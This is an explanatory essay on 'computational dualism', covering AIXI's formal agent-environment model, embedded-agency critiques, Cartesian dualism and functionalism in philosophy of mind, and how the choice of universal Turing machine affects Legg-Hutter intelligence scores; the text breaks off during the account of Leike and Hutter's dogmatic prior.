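# Computational dualism: modelling an agent as a program separate from its hardware and its world

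## An agent as a program outside its world

Computational dualism is the practice of treating an intelligent machine as software separate from its hardware. The name comes from Michael Timothy Bennett, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Australian National University, and alludes to Descartes, who held that the mind is a different substance from the body. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argued that what a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so nobody can tell how intelligent a program is from the program alone.

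Other critics use the word "dualist", or "Cartesian", for a different separation, between an agent and its environment. In many formal theories of agency, the two exchange signals, but the agent has no body in the environment. In the philosophy of mind, dualism is the theory that mind and body are "in some fundamental sense, different kinds of things", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003). Both groups of critics borrow the term loosely, but they criticise the same mathematical model, which is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. The purest form of the model is an idealised agent called AIXI.

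### The exchange of actions and percepts

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, defines the model in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). Time is divided into numbered cycles. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For a program that plays chess, an action is a move, an observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 in the cycle when the program wins and 0 in every other cycle.

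A policy is the rule that maps the whole history of actions and percepts to the agent's next action. The environment is a similar rule that maps the history and the agent's latest action to the next percept, or to a probability for each possible percept. Hutter points out that the two sides are symmetrical until reward is introduced. The agent's task is then to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, while the environment has no task. Hutter justifies this asymmetry on practical grounds, since humans will one day be the environment with which such an agent communicates and will want to dictate what counts as good.

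Hutter formalises the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. The two machines share two tapes. The agent writes its action on one, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads that percept. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations. Hutter specifies that the work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", so the agent and environment interact only through the shared tapes.

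If the agent knows exactly which environment it faces, and its lifetime and choices are finite, the best policy can be found by checking every possible behaviour and keeping the one with the highest total reward. Hutter attaches little importance to this result because assuming a fully known environment removes everything difficult, and the interesting case is an agent that does not know which environment it faces.

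### Weighing every computable environment

AIXI handles that ignorance with a method from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. The method requires a universal Turing machine (UTM), a single machine that can run any program supplied to it as a string of bits. Every computable environment corresponds to some program $q$ for that machine, with a length of $\ell(q)$ bits. The universal prior gives each program the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the probability of producing the program by flipping a fair coin once for each bit. Shorter programs therefore get more weight, which is a formal version of Ockham's razor, though the choice of UTM determines which programs are short.

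For pure prediction the method works very well. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, predictions from the universal prior converge rapidly to the true probabilities. Hutter's step was to put this prior in the place of the unknown environment in the agent's decision problem. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI, give the resulting rule in *Embedded Agency* (2019):

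$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $U$ is the UTM, $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The final sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that output exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The early part of that sequence has already happened, so AIXI learns from it by excluding every program that gets a past percept wrong. The square bracket holds the reward still to come along one possible future. The sums and maxima in the middle work backwards from the last cycle. Each sum averages over what the environment may return, and each maximum picks the best action given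 what the agent will have seen by then. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

For example, suppose only two environments are possible, and the agent can press L or R. The program for the first environment is 3 bits long and the program for the second is 5 bits long, so their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$. Dividing each weight by their total, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The first environment gives a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R, and the second gives the reverse. If the agent acts for only one cycle, its expected reward is 0.8 for L and 0.2 for R, so it presses L.

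With two cycles, the agent can use the result of its first press to choose its second. If it presses L first, then with probability 0.8 it receives a reward, which shows that it is in the first environment, so it presses L again and ends with 2. With probability 0.2 it receives nothing, which shows that it is in the second, so it switches to R and ends with 1. The expected total is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$. Pressing R first gives $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. The agent therefore still starts with L, but it now loses only one reward if its first guess is wrong.

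Hutter discusses a harsher variant, which he calls HeavenHell. The right first action gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and the wrong one gives 0. Whatever an uninformed agent does first, there is an environment in which that action is the wrong one. With the weights above, AIXI would press L, and if the 5-bit program were the true one, it would receive 0 in every later cycle. Hutter therefore claims only that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in some, not that AIXI does best in every environment.

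The real AIXI weighs infinitely many programs instead of two, and no computer can carry out the calculation. Hutter therefore describes a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only policies up to length $l$ and lets each run for time $t$. Its computing time is still of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, so each extra bit of permitted length doubles it.

### What the model takes for granted

Four assumptions sit in this construction, and critics of the model disagree about which of them matters most.

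The agent and its world interact only through two tapes. The designer chooses the tapes' alphabet before the first cycle, and the channel never changes after that. Heat, a power cut or someone tampering with the hardware can therefore reach the agent only as a percept.

In this model, the environment's machine waits until the agent has written its action, however long that takes, and the agent's calculations use none of the environment's energy or memory. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an actual machine built to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never act.

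The private work tape means that nothing in the environment can read, damage or alter the agent's code or memory. Orseau and Ring call such an agent "immortal". They warn that a real agent built on this assumption may take great risks, because it does not recognise that something outside could alter its memory or the device on which it runs.

The agent does not appear in its own hypotheses, which are programs that take actions as input and produce percepts as output. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) writes the probability that an environment $\nu$ assigns to a series of percepts as $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, with percepts to the left of the double bar and actions to the right. A hypothesis predicts the percepts but takes the actions as given. It can describe a robot whose arm rises when the command "lift" comes in, but not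 the process that issued the command. AIXI could not fully describe that process anyway, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of it. Demski and Garrabrant remark that such an agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the world it reasons about.

A false idealisation is acceptable if the falsehood does little harm in the cases at hand. Even Orseau and Ring grant that the framework has been "quite successful as a working hypothesis". For a chess program, leaving out the chance that somebody will unplug the server does very little harm. The falsehood matters more once an agent's actions can affect its own hardware, or once the world changes while the agent is still calculating. Hutter knew of this gap and discusses the peculiarities of mortal, embodied agents in the closing remarks of his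 2003 paper.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain what is missing by comparing two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. To him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can work out at once how any particular game would respond to particular presses. He also has no reason to think about himself. His brain is outside the game and nothing in the game can change it, so he can treat himself as an indivisible atom. AIXI is a good theoretical model of Alexei.

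Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, and her decision is one of the facts in that world, so she has no separate function to optimise. Because she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to call that action better than the ones she did not take. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it, let alone weigh every hypothesis as AIXI does. She can modify herself, and then has to worry about whether the modified Emmy will keep her goals. And because she is built from the same material as everything around her, she has parts, some of which may begin to pursue goals of their own.

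Demski and Garrabrant call agents in Emmy's position embedded, and they warn against treating these four difficulties as separate. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. If two robots run Emmy's code and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether her decision controls one of them or both. Being smaller than her world can therefore also leave Emmy without a clearly defined output channel.

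Demski and Garrabrant's objection is more basic than Orseau and Ring's warning about risk. The old model can at least describe the mistake of an agent that ignores threats to its own memory, because the agent has left a danger out of its calculations. Emmy cannot even set up the calculation, because an arg max needs a function from actions to rewards and she does not have one. But the critics had little to put in AIXI's place. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they use AIXI as "a bit of a foil", and say that they feel they understand how Alexei works and want the same understanding of Emmy. Their essay surveys the obstacles to a theory of how agents like Emmy work.

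The video game comparison holds only if we ignore the player's physical surroundings. A human player has a body in the same room as the console and could, for example, spill coffee on it.

### The history of the label

The idea that the division between hardware and software repeats the old one between body and mind was published well before Bennett's paper. The philosopher Mario Bunge (2010) titled a chapter of his book *Matter and Mind* "Brain and computer: the hardware/software dualism". In it he discussed theories of the human mind and criticized computationalism, the thesis that all mental processes are computations. He regarded this thesis as the current version of an error he found in Descartes, that of treating the mind as a reasoning engine and overlooking motivation and emotion.

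The word "dualism" entered the theory of artificial agents by another route. Orseau and Ring wrote in 2012 that the usual framework, in which the agent's computation happens outside the environment, is "reminiscent of dualism in the theory of mind". They proposed a framework closer to physicalism, in which the environment itself computes the agent. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter, from the school that developed AIXI, used the term to classify the model, writing that it "is dualistic: the agent is distinct from the environment". They note that dualistic decision making in a known environment is a straightforward calculation of expected utilities, and that decision theorists have split into rival camps over the non-dualistic case.

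Demski and Garrabrant also use the word "dualistic". "Cartesian" appears in an undated page on embedded agency at LessWrong, an online forum with close ties to MIRI, in a statement that agents in this universe do not have "Cartesian or dualistic boundaries". By 2025 Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, had accepted this criticism. He and Wyeth open their paper by describing the original agent as "a Cartesian dualist".

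Bennett presents "computational dualism" as his own concept, and he seems to have developed it independently of the MIRI discussion. An early draft of his paper cites neither Orseau and Ring nor Demski and Garrabrant. It draws instead on a technical result about AIXI's dependence on its UTM, and on enactivism, the view that cognition consists in an organism's activity in its surroundings and is not confined to the brain. The early draft states its proposal in terms of hypotheses in an "implementable language", and defines artificial general intelligence as an agent that always selects the best hypothesis. The later version uses policies in an "abstraction layer", a finite set of facts in which one can describe a particular embodied system. The term has since acquired a set definition, and *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes it as the framing of intelligence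 as "a disembodied software policy interacting with the world through an interpreter".

### Two separations under one name

That formula conflates the separation of a program from the hardware that runs it ("disembodied software") with the separation of an agent from its environment ("interacting with the world"). A theory can include either separation without the other.

Bennett describes an agent in its world with three functions. Let $f_1$ be the software, $f_2$ the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ the reality in which that behaviour succeeds or fails, including any body. The outcome is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, a notation Bennett concedes is very informal. Changing $f_2$ may change the outcome even if $f_1$ stays the same bit for bit. For example, the same string of bits does something different, or nothing at all, on a processor with a different instruction set. A claim about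 how well $f_1$ performs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interpreter. This would be true even if the channel between the machine and the world were free of noise and nothing could damage the machine.

The split between agent and environment does not require software. Hutter begins with a "cybernetic system", which he describes as a control circuit with an input, an output and an internal state. This could be an analogue circuit with no program, and it would still be separate from its environment, connected only through its input and output. Hutter introduces Turing machines only later, to model both the agent and the environment.

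Most of the critics object to this second split but not the first. Orseau and Ring object that the agent's computation happens outside the world, but the agent in their own framework is still a string of code that a machine interprets. Demski and Garrabrant still describe agents as programs too. Their simple example of an agent reasoning about its own choice consists of a few lines of source code for the agent and a few more for the universe.

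Bennett starts from the split between software and hardware. His remedy is to rearrange the functions as $f_2(f_3(f_1))$, where the laws of nature are the interpreter, the environment runs on them, and the mind happens within the environment. This removes the split, and he then finds "little point in preserving the distinction" between agent and environment either, since nobody needs to define an agent without an environment.

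Arguments for dropping one separation therefore do not automatically count against the other. If Bennett is right that performance depends on the interpreter, it does not follow that an agent must model its own circuits, or that an arg max over actions makes no sense. Emmy's difficulties may be as serious as Demski and Garrabrant believe, but an animal has them too, whether or not anyone describes its brain as running a program.

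## Dualism in the philosophy of mind, and whether software repeats it

Whether Bennett's comparison with Descartes is fair depends on what Descartes claimed and which of those claims a theorist must share to count as a dualist. Since Descartes, philosophers have applied the words "dualist" and "Cartesian" to views he would not have recognised.

### Descartes and the pineal gland

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes argued that mind and body are distinct substances, meaning that each could exist without the other. He had a clear idea of himself as something that thinks and takes up no space, and a clear idea of body as something that takes up space and does not think. God could create separately whatever Descartes could clearly conceive separately, so mind and body could exist apart.

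The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected at once to the step from what someone can conceive to what is possible. A person who knows that a triangle has a right angle, but does not know Pythagoras' theorem, may think he can conceive of the triangle without the property the theorem proves, but no such triangle could exist. Descartes' clear idea of a mind without a body might be incomplete in the same way.

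Descartes held that mind and body are separate but affect each other. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), he placed their meeting point in the pineal gland, a small organ near the centre of the brain. He chose it partly because a person has only one thought of an object at a time, and the gland is single, while other parts of the brain come in pairs, as the eyes and ears do. He thought that a fine fluid, the "animal spirits", flows through the nerves to the muscles. The soul raises an arm by moving the gland, which redirects the fluid. When fluid coming from the senses moves the gland, the soul has a sensation. Descartes added that each act of will is naturally paired with a particular movement of the gland, but that habit can change the pairing.

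### Elisabeth's question

Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia had already asked how such an exchange could work. In her letter of May 1643, the first in *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), she wrote that how a thing moves depends on how hard and in what manner it is pushed, and on the shape and surface of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and only something that takes up space has a shape or a surface. Descartes had denied that the soul takes up space, so Elisabeth could not see how an immaterial thing could touch anything.

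Peixoto argues in *What did Elisabeth ask Descartes?* that a century of scholarship that silenced Elisabeth has distorted the meaning of this letter. Elisabeth was certainly asking for more than a mechanism. She wanted a definition of the soul that gave its nature as well as its activity, which is thinking.

Descartes replied by comparing the soul to weight. People used to imagine weight as a separate quality inside a stone that carried it towards the centre of the earth, and nobody supposed that the weight did this by pressing a surface against the stone. Descartes thought this account of stones was false, but that it showed we already have an idea of one thing moving another without contact. He thought the proper use of this idea was to understand how the soul moves the body.

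In June, Elisabeth answered that a mistake about falling stones gave her no reason to believe that something immaterial can push a body, and that she would find it easier to grant the soul matter and extension. She also objected that a bodily disorder can take away a person's ability to reason well, which is hard to understand if the soul can exist without the body and has nothing in common with it.

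In his last reply to Elisabeth that June, Descartes said that people learn about the union of soul and body from ordinary life, not from philosophical reflection. He wrote that the mind cannot clearly conceive their union and their distinction together, because it would have to think of them as both one thing and two. This may explain why the union seems obscure, but it does not explain how the soul moves the gland.

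### From a second substance to supervenience

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that such questions came from a confusion about words. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagined a visitor who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Ryle called this a category mistake, because the visitor takes the university for another item of the same kind, when it is the way everything he has seen is organised. Ryle accused Descartes of the same mistake about the mind, and mocked his view of it as a ghost in a machine. Ryle held that calling someone intelligent describes how she acts and would act, not a second, hidden process behind her actions.

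Someone who had inspected every circuit and stored charge in a computer, and still asked where the program was, would be repeating the visitor's mistake. Bennett takes much the same view when he writes that software is "nothing more than the configuration of hardware".

Many later philosophers thought that Ryle gave too little weight to inner mental states, but they did not want to bring back a second substance. They described the dependence of mind on matter as supervenience. The mind supervenes on the physical if any two beings that match in every physical respect must also match mentally. Descartes has to reject this, because on his view two bodies could match in every particle while only one was joined to a soul.

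The dependence runs in one direction only. Two people may both believe that it is raining although their brains differ. Bennett reverses this in his summary of the idea, writing that things that are exactly the same mentally must be the same physically. If that held for software, only identical phones could run the same app. He is correct when he writes about software that two computers alike down to the value of every bit must have the same software. The slip does not affect his argument, but it obscures the possibility functionalists rely on, that physically different things can be in the same mental state.

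### Functionalism and multiple realizability

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, then every creature that can feel pain must be capable of that state, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses. Their brains differ so much that this seems unlikely. But they may all have a state that is caused by injury and causes distress and attempts to escape. Functionalists define mental states by such roles. The claim that different materials can fill the same role is called multiple realizability.

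Suppose a machine sells a drink for two coins. After the first coin, it enters a state in which one more coin will release a drink. That state might be a raised lever in one machine and an electric charge in a memory cell in another. "One coin paid" describes both correctly, because it specifies only what leads to the state and what follows from it.

Putnam proposed that a Turing machine could specify the roles that make up a mind. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) reconstruct his reasoning in *From Maps to Metabolism* from three premises: the same Turing machine can run on different hardware, the same psychological state can occur in different organisms, and psychological states are defined by their function. Putnam concluded that the best explanation is that a Turing machine specifies an organism's psychological states. Because this is an inference to the best explanation, someone can accept all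 three premises and still prefer another explanation.

For example, one could accept that functional roles define mental states but deny that the mind is a Turing machine. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes functionalism from computational functionalism, which adds that the organisation that matters is computational. He points out that digestion is also a function, but it necessarily involves particular material properties. If some mental functions resemble digestion in this way, functionalism could be true even though no program is sufficient for a mind.

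Functionalism by itself does not settle whether souls exist. Putnam acknowledged that a body with a soul, if there are such things, could have the right functional organisation. Most functionalists are physicalists, but they need a further reason to believe that physical things fill all the functional roles.

### Searle's charge against strong AI

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used this neutrality against the computational version of the theory. He argued against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. In his best-known argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. His written answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Since the man runs the program without understanding Chinese, Searle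 concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still understand nothing. Defenders can insist that the man now contains a system that understands, even though he does not. Searle thinks this begs the question.

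Near the end of the article, Searle gives a separate argument that strong AI is dualist. A program is independent of the machine that runs it. If thinking consists in running the right program, then the brain is one of indefinitely many devices that could think, and its chemistry has no special connection with thought. Searle remarks that "a Cartesian mental substance, or a Hegelian world spirit" could run the program equally well. He concludes that strong AI presupposes that "where the mind is concerned, the brain doesn't matter".

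Searle writes that this dualism is "not the traditional Cartesian variety", because nobody in the field claims that there are two sorts of substance. He still calls it Cartesian because it denies any intrinsic connection between what is mental about the mind and the actual properties of the brain. His own view does not restrict minds to human tissue. Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, but he says only experiment could settle that, just as only experiment could show whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He denies that a program alone could produce a mind, just as nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk.

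Functionalists can reply that the argument confuses needing no particular material with needing no material. Engineers can build a bridge from stone, steel or wood, but they cannot build one from nothing, or from water. Seth, a critic of the computational theory, makes the similar point that multiple realizability does not imply that every physical system can have every mental state. A role needs something physical to fill it, at least in a physical world, and whatever fills it must have the right causal powers.

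Searle's own wording helps the functionalist here, because he defines strong AI as the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". A programmed computer is a physical object, and the claim is about that object while it runs, not about the program alone. So when he complains later in the article that strong AI is about programs, "and programs are not machines", he is describing a cruder view than the one he defined.

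The reply does not answer the whole objection. A computational functionalist thinks the material matters only because it runs the program. Searle believes that the brain's causal powers matter in some further way. He agrees that future engineers might build devices with those powers, but says that the thesis would then no longer be about programs. The two sides disagree about which physical properties produce a mind, and people who deny that souls exist can take either side.

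### Dennett's Cartesian materialism

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "Cartesian materialism" for a different error. People who make it have given up the immaterial soul but still assume that there is a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious. If such a place existed, a person would experience signals in the order they reached it.

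Dennett's evidence includes an experiment in which a red spot flashes briefly and then a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report seeing a single moving spot that turns green about halfway across. But the colour seems to change before the green spot flashes, when the brain has no information about it yet. Perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has filled in the middle, or perhaps it revises the memory afterwards. Dennett argued that nothing could decide between these accounts, because no point in the brain marks when a signal becomes conscious.

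Dennett's criticism does not count against separating software from hardware. He compared the conscious mind to a virtual machine, a program that makes one kind of computer behave like another. His criticism is more relevant to the separation of agent from environment. In AIXI's model, every observation reaches the agent as a finished symbol in a numbered cycle, so there is a definite point where the world ends and the agent begins. Dennett denied that anything in a brain corresponds to such a point, though he was writing about consciousness, not how actions are chosen.

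### How far the analogy with Descartes holds

In Bennett's comparison, software corresponds to the mind, hardware to the body, and the interpreter to the pineal gland. The gland is a good match for the interpreter because Descartes held that each act of will is paired with a movement of the gland and that this pairing can change. If it did, the same act of will would move the body differently. An interpreter likewise pairs each program with behaviour, so in both cases one must know the pairing to tell what the act of will or the program does.

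The comparison fails because software depends on hardware. Descartes thought the mind could survive the destruction of every body in the universe, whereas Bennett grants that software supervenes on hardware. He allows for one exception, a Platonic realm of pure mathematics in which programs exist on their own. Some people believe in something similar. According to *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), the biologist Michael Levin treats physical systems as "interfaces" through which patterns from outside the physical world can enter it. This view is much closer to Descartes', but a computer scientist doesn't need to hold it to compare two programs.

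Elisabeth's question is also easy to answer for software. A program in a computer's memory is a pattern of electric charges, and those charges switch transistors that move other charges. The interpreter is either the processor, which is hardware, or another program that the processor runs. Nothing without extension has to push something extended at any stage, so software has no interaction problem.

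The claim that software supervenes on hardware assumes that the physical facts about a machine determine which program it runs. Putnam later raised a difficulty for this assumption, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates with a rock. Given enough freedom in labelling, someone could match the changing positions of the rock's atoms to the steps of any computation. The usual reply is that one matching run is not enough. A device that produces 9 from 3 and 3 is multiplying only if it would also have produced the right product from other numbers.

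That requirement excludes the rock, but some ambiguity remains. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If a high voltage stands for 1, the circuit computes AND, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If it stands for 0, the same circuit computes OR, because it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. Each description holds for every possible input.

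Bishop and Nasuto believe that this kind of dependence on an observer cannot be removed. Supporters of "mechanistic" theories of computation reject a sharp division between software and hardware, and treat computation as a property of organised physical mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto consider these theories an advance, but argue that someone must still choose what counts as a state, where the system ends and how to map its states to symbols. If they are right, software depends on these choices as well as on hardware. A functionalist can answer that the circuit has the same causal organisation whichever label it receives, and that this organisation is what matters for a mind. Neither view supports Descartes, since the people who choose the labels are physical too.

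Bennett's charge must therefore be that theorists habitually reason about programs as if their hardware did not matter, not that they are substance dualists in the strict sense. He complains that people still equate AI with "immortal" software, a word he takes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, even though every computation that has ever taken place was carried out by a physical machine. A convinced materialist can still rank programs by intelligence without saying what will run them, and Bennett's main example of this is AIXI.

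Bennett and Searle both call their target dualism, but their objections differ, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other. In the Chinese room, the program produces perfect behaviour, and Searle denies that there is any understanding behind it. Bennett's objection is that the behaviour itself changes with the interpreter. He also describes artificial minds purely by their inputs and outputs, in what he calls a behaviourist manner, and likens the policies in his theory to functionalist explanations of the mind, whereas Searle listed a "residual behaviorism" among the mistakes that made strong AI attractive.

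### Whether a brain has separable software

Ignoring the hardware is harmless if the hardware makes no difference to the result. Seth's test for this is causal closure. A high-level description is causally closed if intervening on the finer details would add nothing to what one can determine by intervening at the high level. A spreadsheet passes this test, because someone who knows the numbers and the formula can work out the total. Learning the voltage of every transistor would not improve the answer. Engineers design conventional computers so that this separation holds whenever the machine works properly.

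Evolution does not guarantee such a separation. Seth argues that brains have no sharp line between "mindware" and "wetware". One of his examples is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon copy of the brain would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an unmanageable number of places. In another example, neurons' electrical spikes are usually regarded as their contribution to computation, but some also help protect the cells from damaging by-products of their own metabolism.

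Seth uses such cases against a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each chip reproduces the inputs and outputs of the neuron it replaces, so the person's behaviour never changes, and it seems implausible that consciousness would fade while everything else stayed the same. Seth answers that chips probably could not reproduce those inputs and outputs. He also cites the philosopher Ned Block, who objects that the thought experiment begs the question, since consciousness would change during the replacement if it depended on the material.

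Seth's position is a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious. The dispute that followed concerns consciousness, a narrower subject than intelligence, but much of it is about whether a program can be separated from the material it runs on. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, divide biological naturalists by how they answer that question. Some could accept that a machine might carry out all of the brain's information processing and still deny that the machine would be conscious. Others hold that living tissue processes information in ways that no machine can match.

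Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support the view that a machine with the same processing as a brain would still lack consciousness. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that did the same processing, the patient would behave as before and give the same reports in every test. Since researchers ultimately rely on such reports to study consciousness, they could observe nothing to show that the patient was no longer conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig concede that the view might still be true, and someone who believes that reports are a poor guide to consciousness in machines will not find their argument decisive.

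Experiments can bear on the claim that living tissue has special abilities, but its supporters also have to show that the special feature matters. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that neurons vary continuously and digital computers do not, so a digital simulation of a chaotic brain process will drift from the original. Digital weather simulations drift too, yet they still capture how storms form and how fast they move. A biological naturalist must explain why consciousness depends on the details that the simulation loses. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) similarly objects that it is not always clear which property animals are supposed to have and computers to lack.

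In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner replies to Seth that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case an artificial device could have them too. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) goes further by treating biological naturalism as a possible form of functionalism, because a different physical material might in principle have the causal powers the view requires. This version is compatible with the claim that minds depend on what their parts do, but it still conflicts with the claim that any computer running the right program would be conscious.

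Block frames the remaining disagreement as whether the computational role or the biological "meat" that fills it is crucial for consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports his argument that introspection cannot settle this. Experiments would have to show whether other materials can reproduce the relevant features of living tissue, and that question is still open.

Even if Seth is right about brains, his argument gives Bennett little support when it comes to AI systems on ordinary computers. Those machines have the clean separation between software and hardware that Seth doesn't find in living tissue, and any two correctly working processors of the same design execute the same instructions in the same way. Bennett's objection therefore has to rest on the choice of interpreter.

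## How the choice of interpreter changes what counts as intelligent

Bennett's main evidence that the interpreter matters is a result about how AIXI depends on its universal Turing machine (UTM). Theorists had long known that the choice of UTM was arbitrary, and that the weight of each hypothesis was therefore arbitrary too. They tolerated this because it does only limited harm to a system that only makes predictions.

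### The invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ on a machine $U$, written $K_U(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$. Now take a second universal machine, $V$. Since $U$ can imitate any other machine, some string of bits $q$ makes $U$ treat whatever follows as a program for $V$. Putting $q$ in front of the shortest $V$ program for $x$ gives a $U$ program for $x$, so

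$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + \ell(q).$$

The string $q$ works as a compiler. Its length does not depend on $x$, and the same argument holds with $U$ and $V$ exchanged, so changing the machine alters the complexity of any string by at most a constant. This result is called the invariance theorem. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives a similar bound for probabilities, with a constant factor of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. With a 10-bit compiler, for example, $U$'s prior gives every sequence at least 1/1024 of the probability that $V$'s does.

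When a predictor uses a universal prior on a computable sequence of bits, the number of its mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Using a different machine raises that limit by a constant, which matters less as the sequence gets longer.

The constant can still be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller imagines a natural-looking machine and a string of a million coin tosses. Almost certainly no short program prints the string, so its probability on this machine is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then defines a bad machine that prints the string if its input is 0 and, if the input begins with 1, runs the rest as the natural machine would. The bad machine gives the string a probability above 1/2, but it is also universal, and the theory provides no reason to prefer the natural machine.

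The choice of interpreter also matters when data are scarce. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a "gruesome" machine on which a string of zeros followed by ones is simpler than one of only zeros. The usual defence is that predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. Neth accepts this, but objects that nobody can compute a universal prior. A working predictor must therefore approximate one, and computable approximations do not always converge.

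### Why acting removes the protection

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it discovers its mistakes, but an agent sees only what follows the action it took. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for this reason AIXI can have no invariance theorem. As AIXI acts, its estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it never takes may not. If the prior wrongly makes an action look disastrous, AIXI avoids it and never receives the percept that would correct the error.

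Measuring the damage requires a score. In 2007 the computer scientist Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi .$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_\nu$ is the weight that the universal prior gives to $\nu$. In the earlier example with two buttons, pressing L once would score 0.8 and pressing R 0.2. On a machine where the lengths of the two environments' programs were swapped, L would score 0.2 and R 0.8.

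The sum is the same weighted average that AIXI maximises, so AIXI gets the highest possible score as long as the agent and the score use the same UTM. The UTM turned out to be a parameter that strongly affects which agents count as intelligent, although in 2003 Hutter had presented AIXI as a theory without parameters and as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct a prior that keeps AIXI following almost any policy one likes. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, such as always pressing L. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, which averages the predictions of all environments according to their weights. Now define an environment $\nu$ that returns whatever $\xi$ predicts as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the agent's first departure from $\pi$, it returns a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture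 is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi .$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the punishing environment $\nu$ has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture $\xi$ has 0.05. The framework allows weights that add to less than 1, and only their ratio matters here. Dividing by the total of 0.55 gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, and $\xi$ about 0.09. These probabilities don't change while the agent follows $\pi$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts until it stops.

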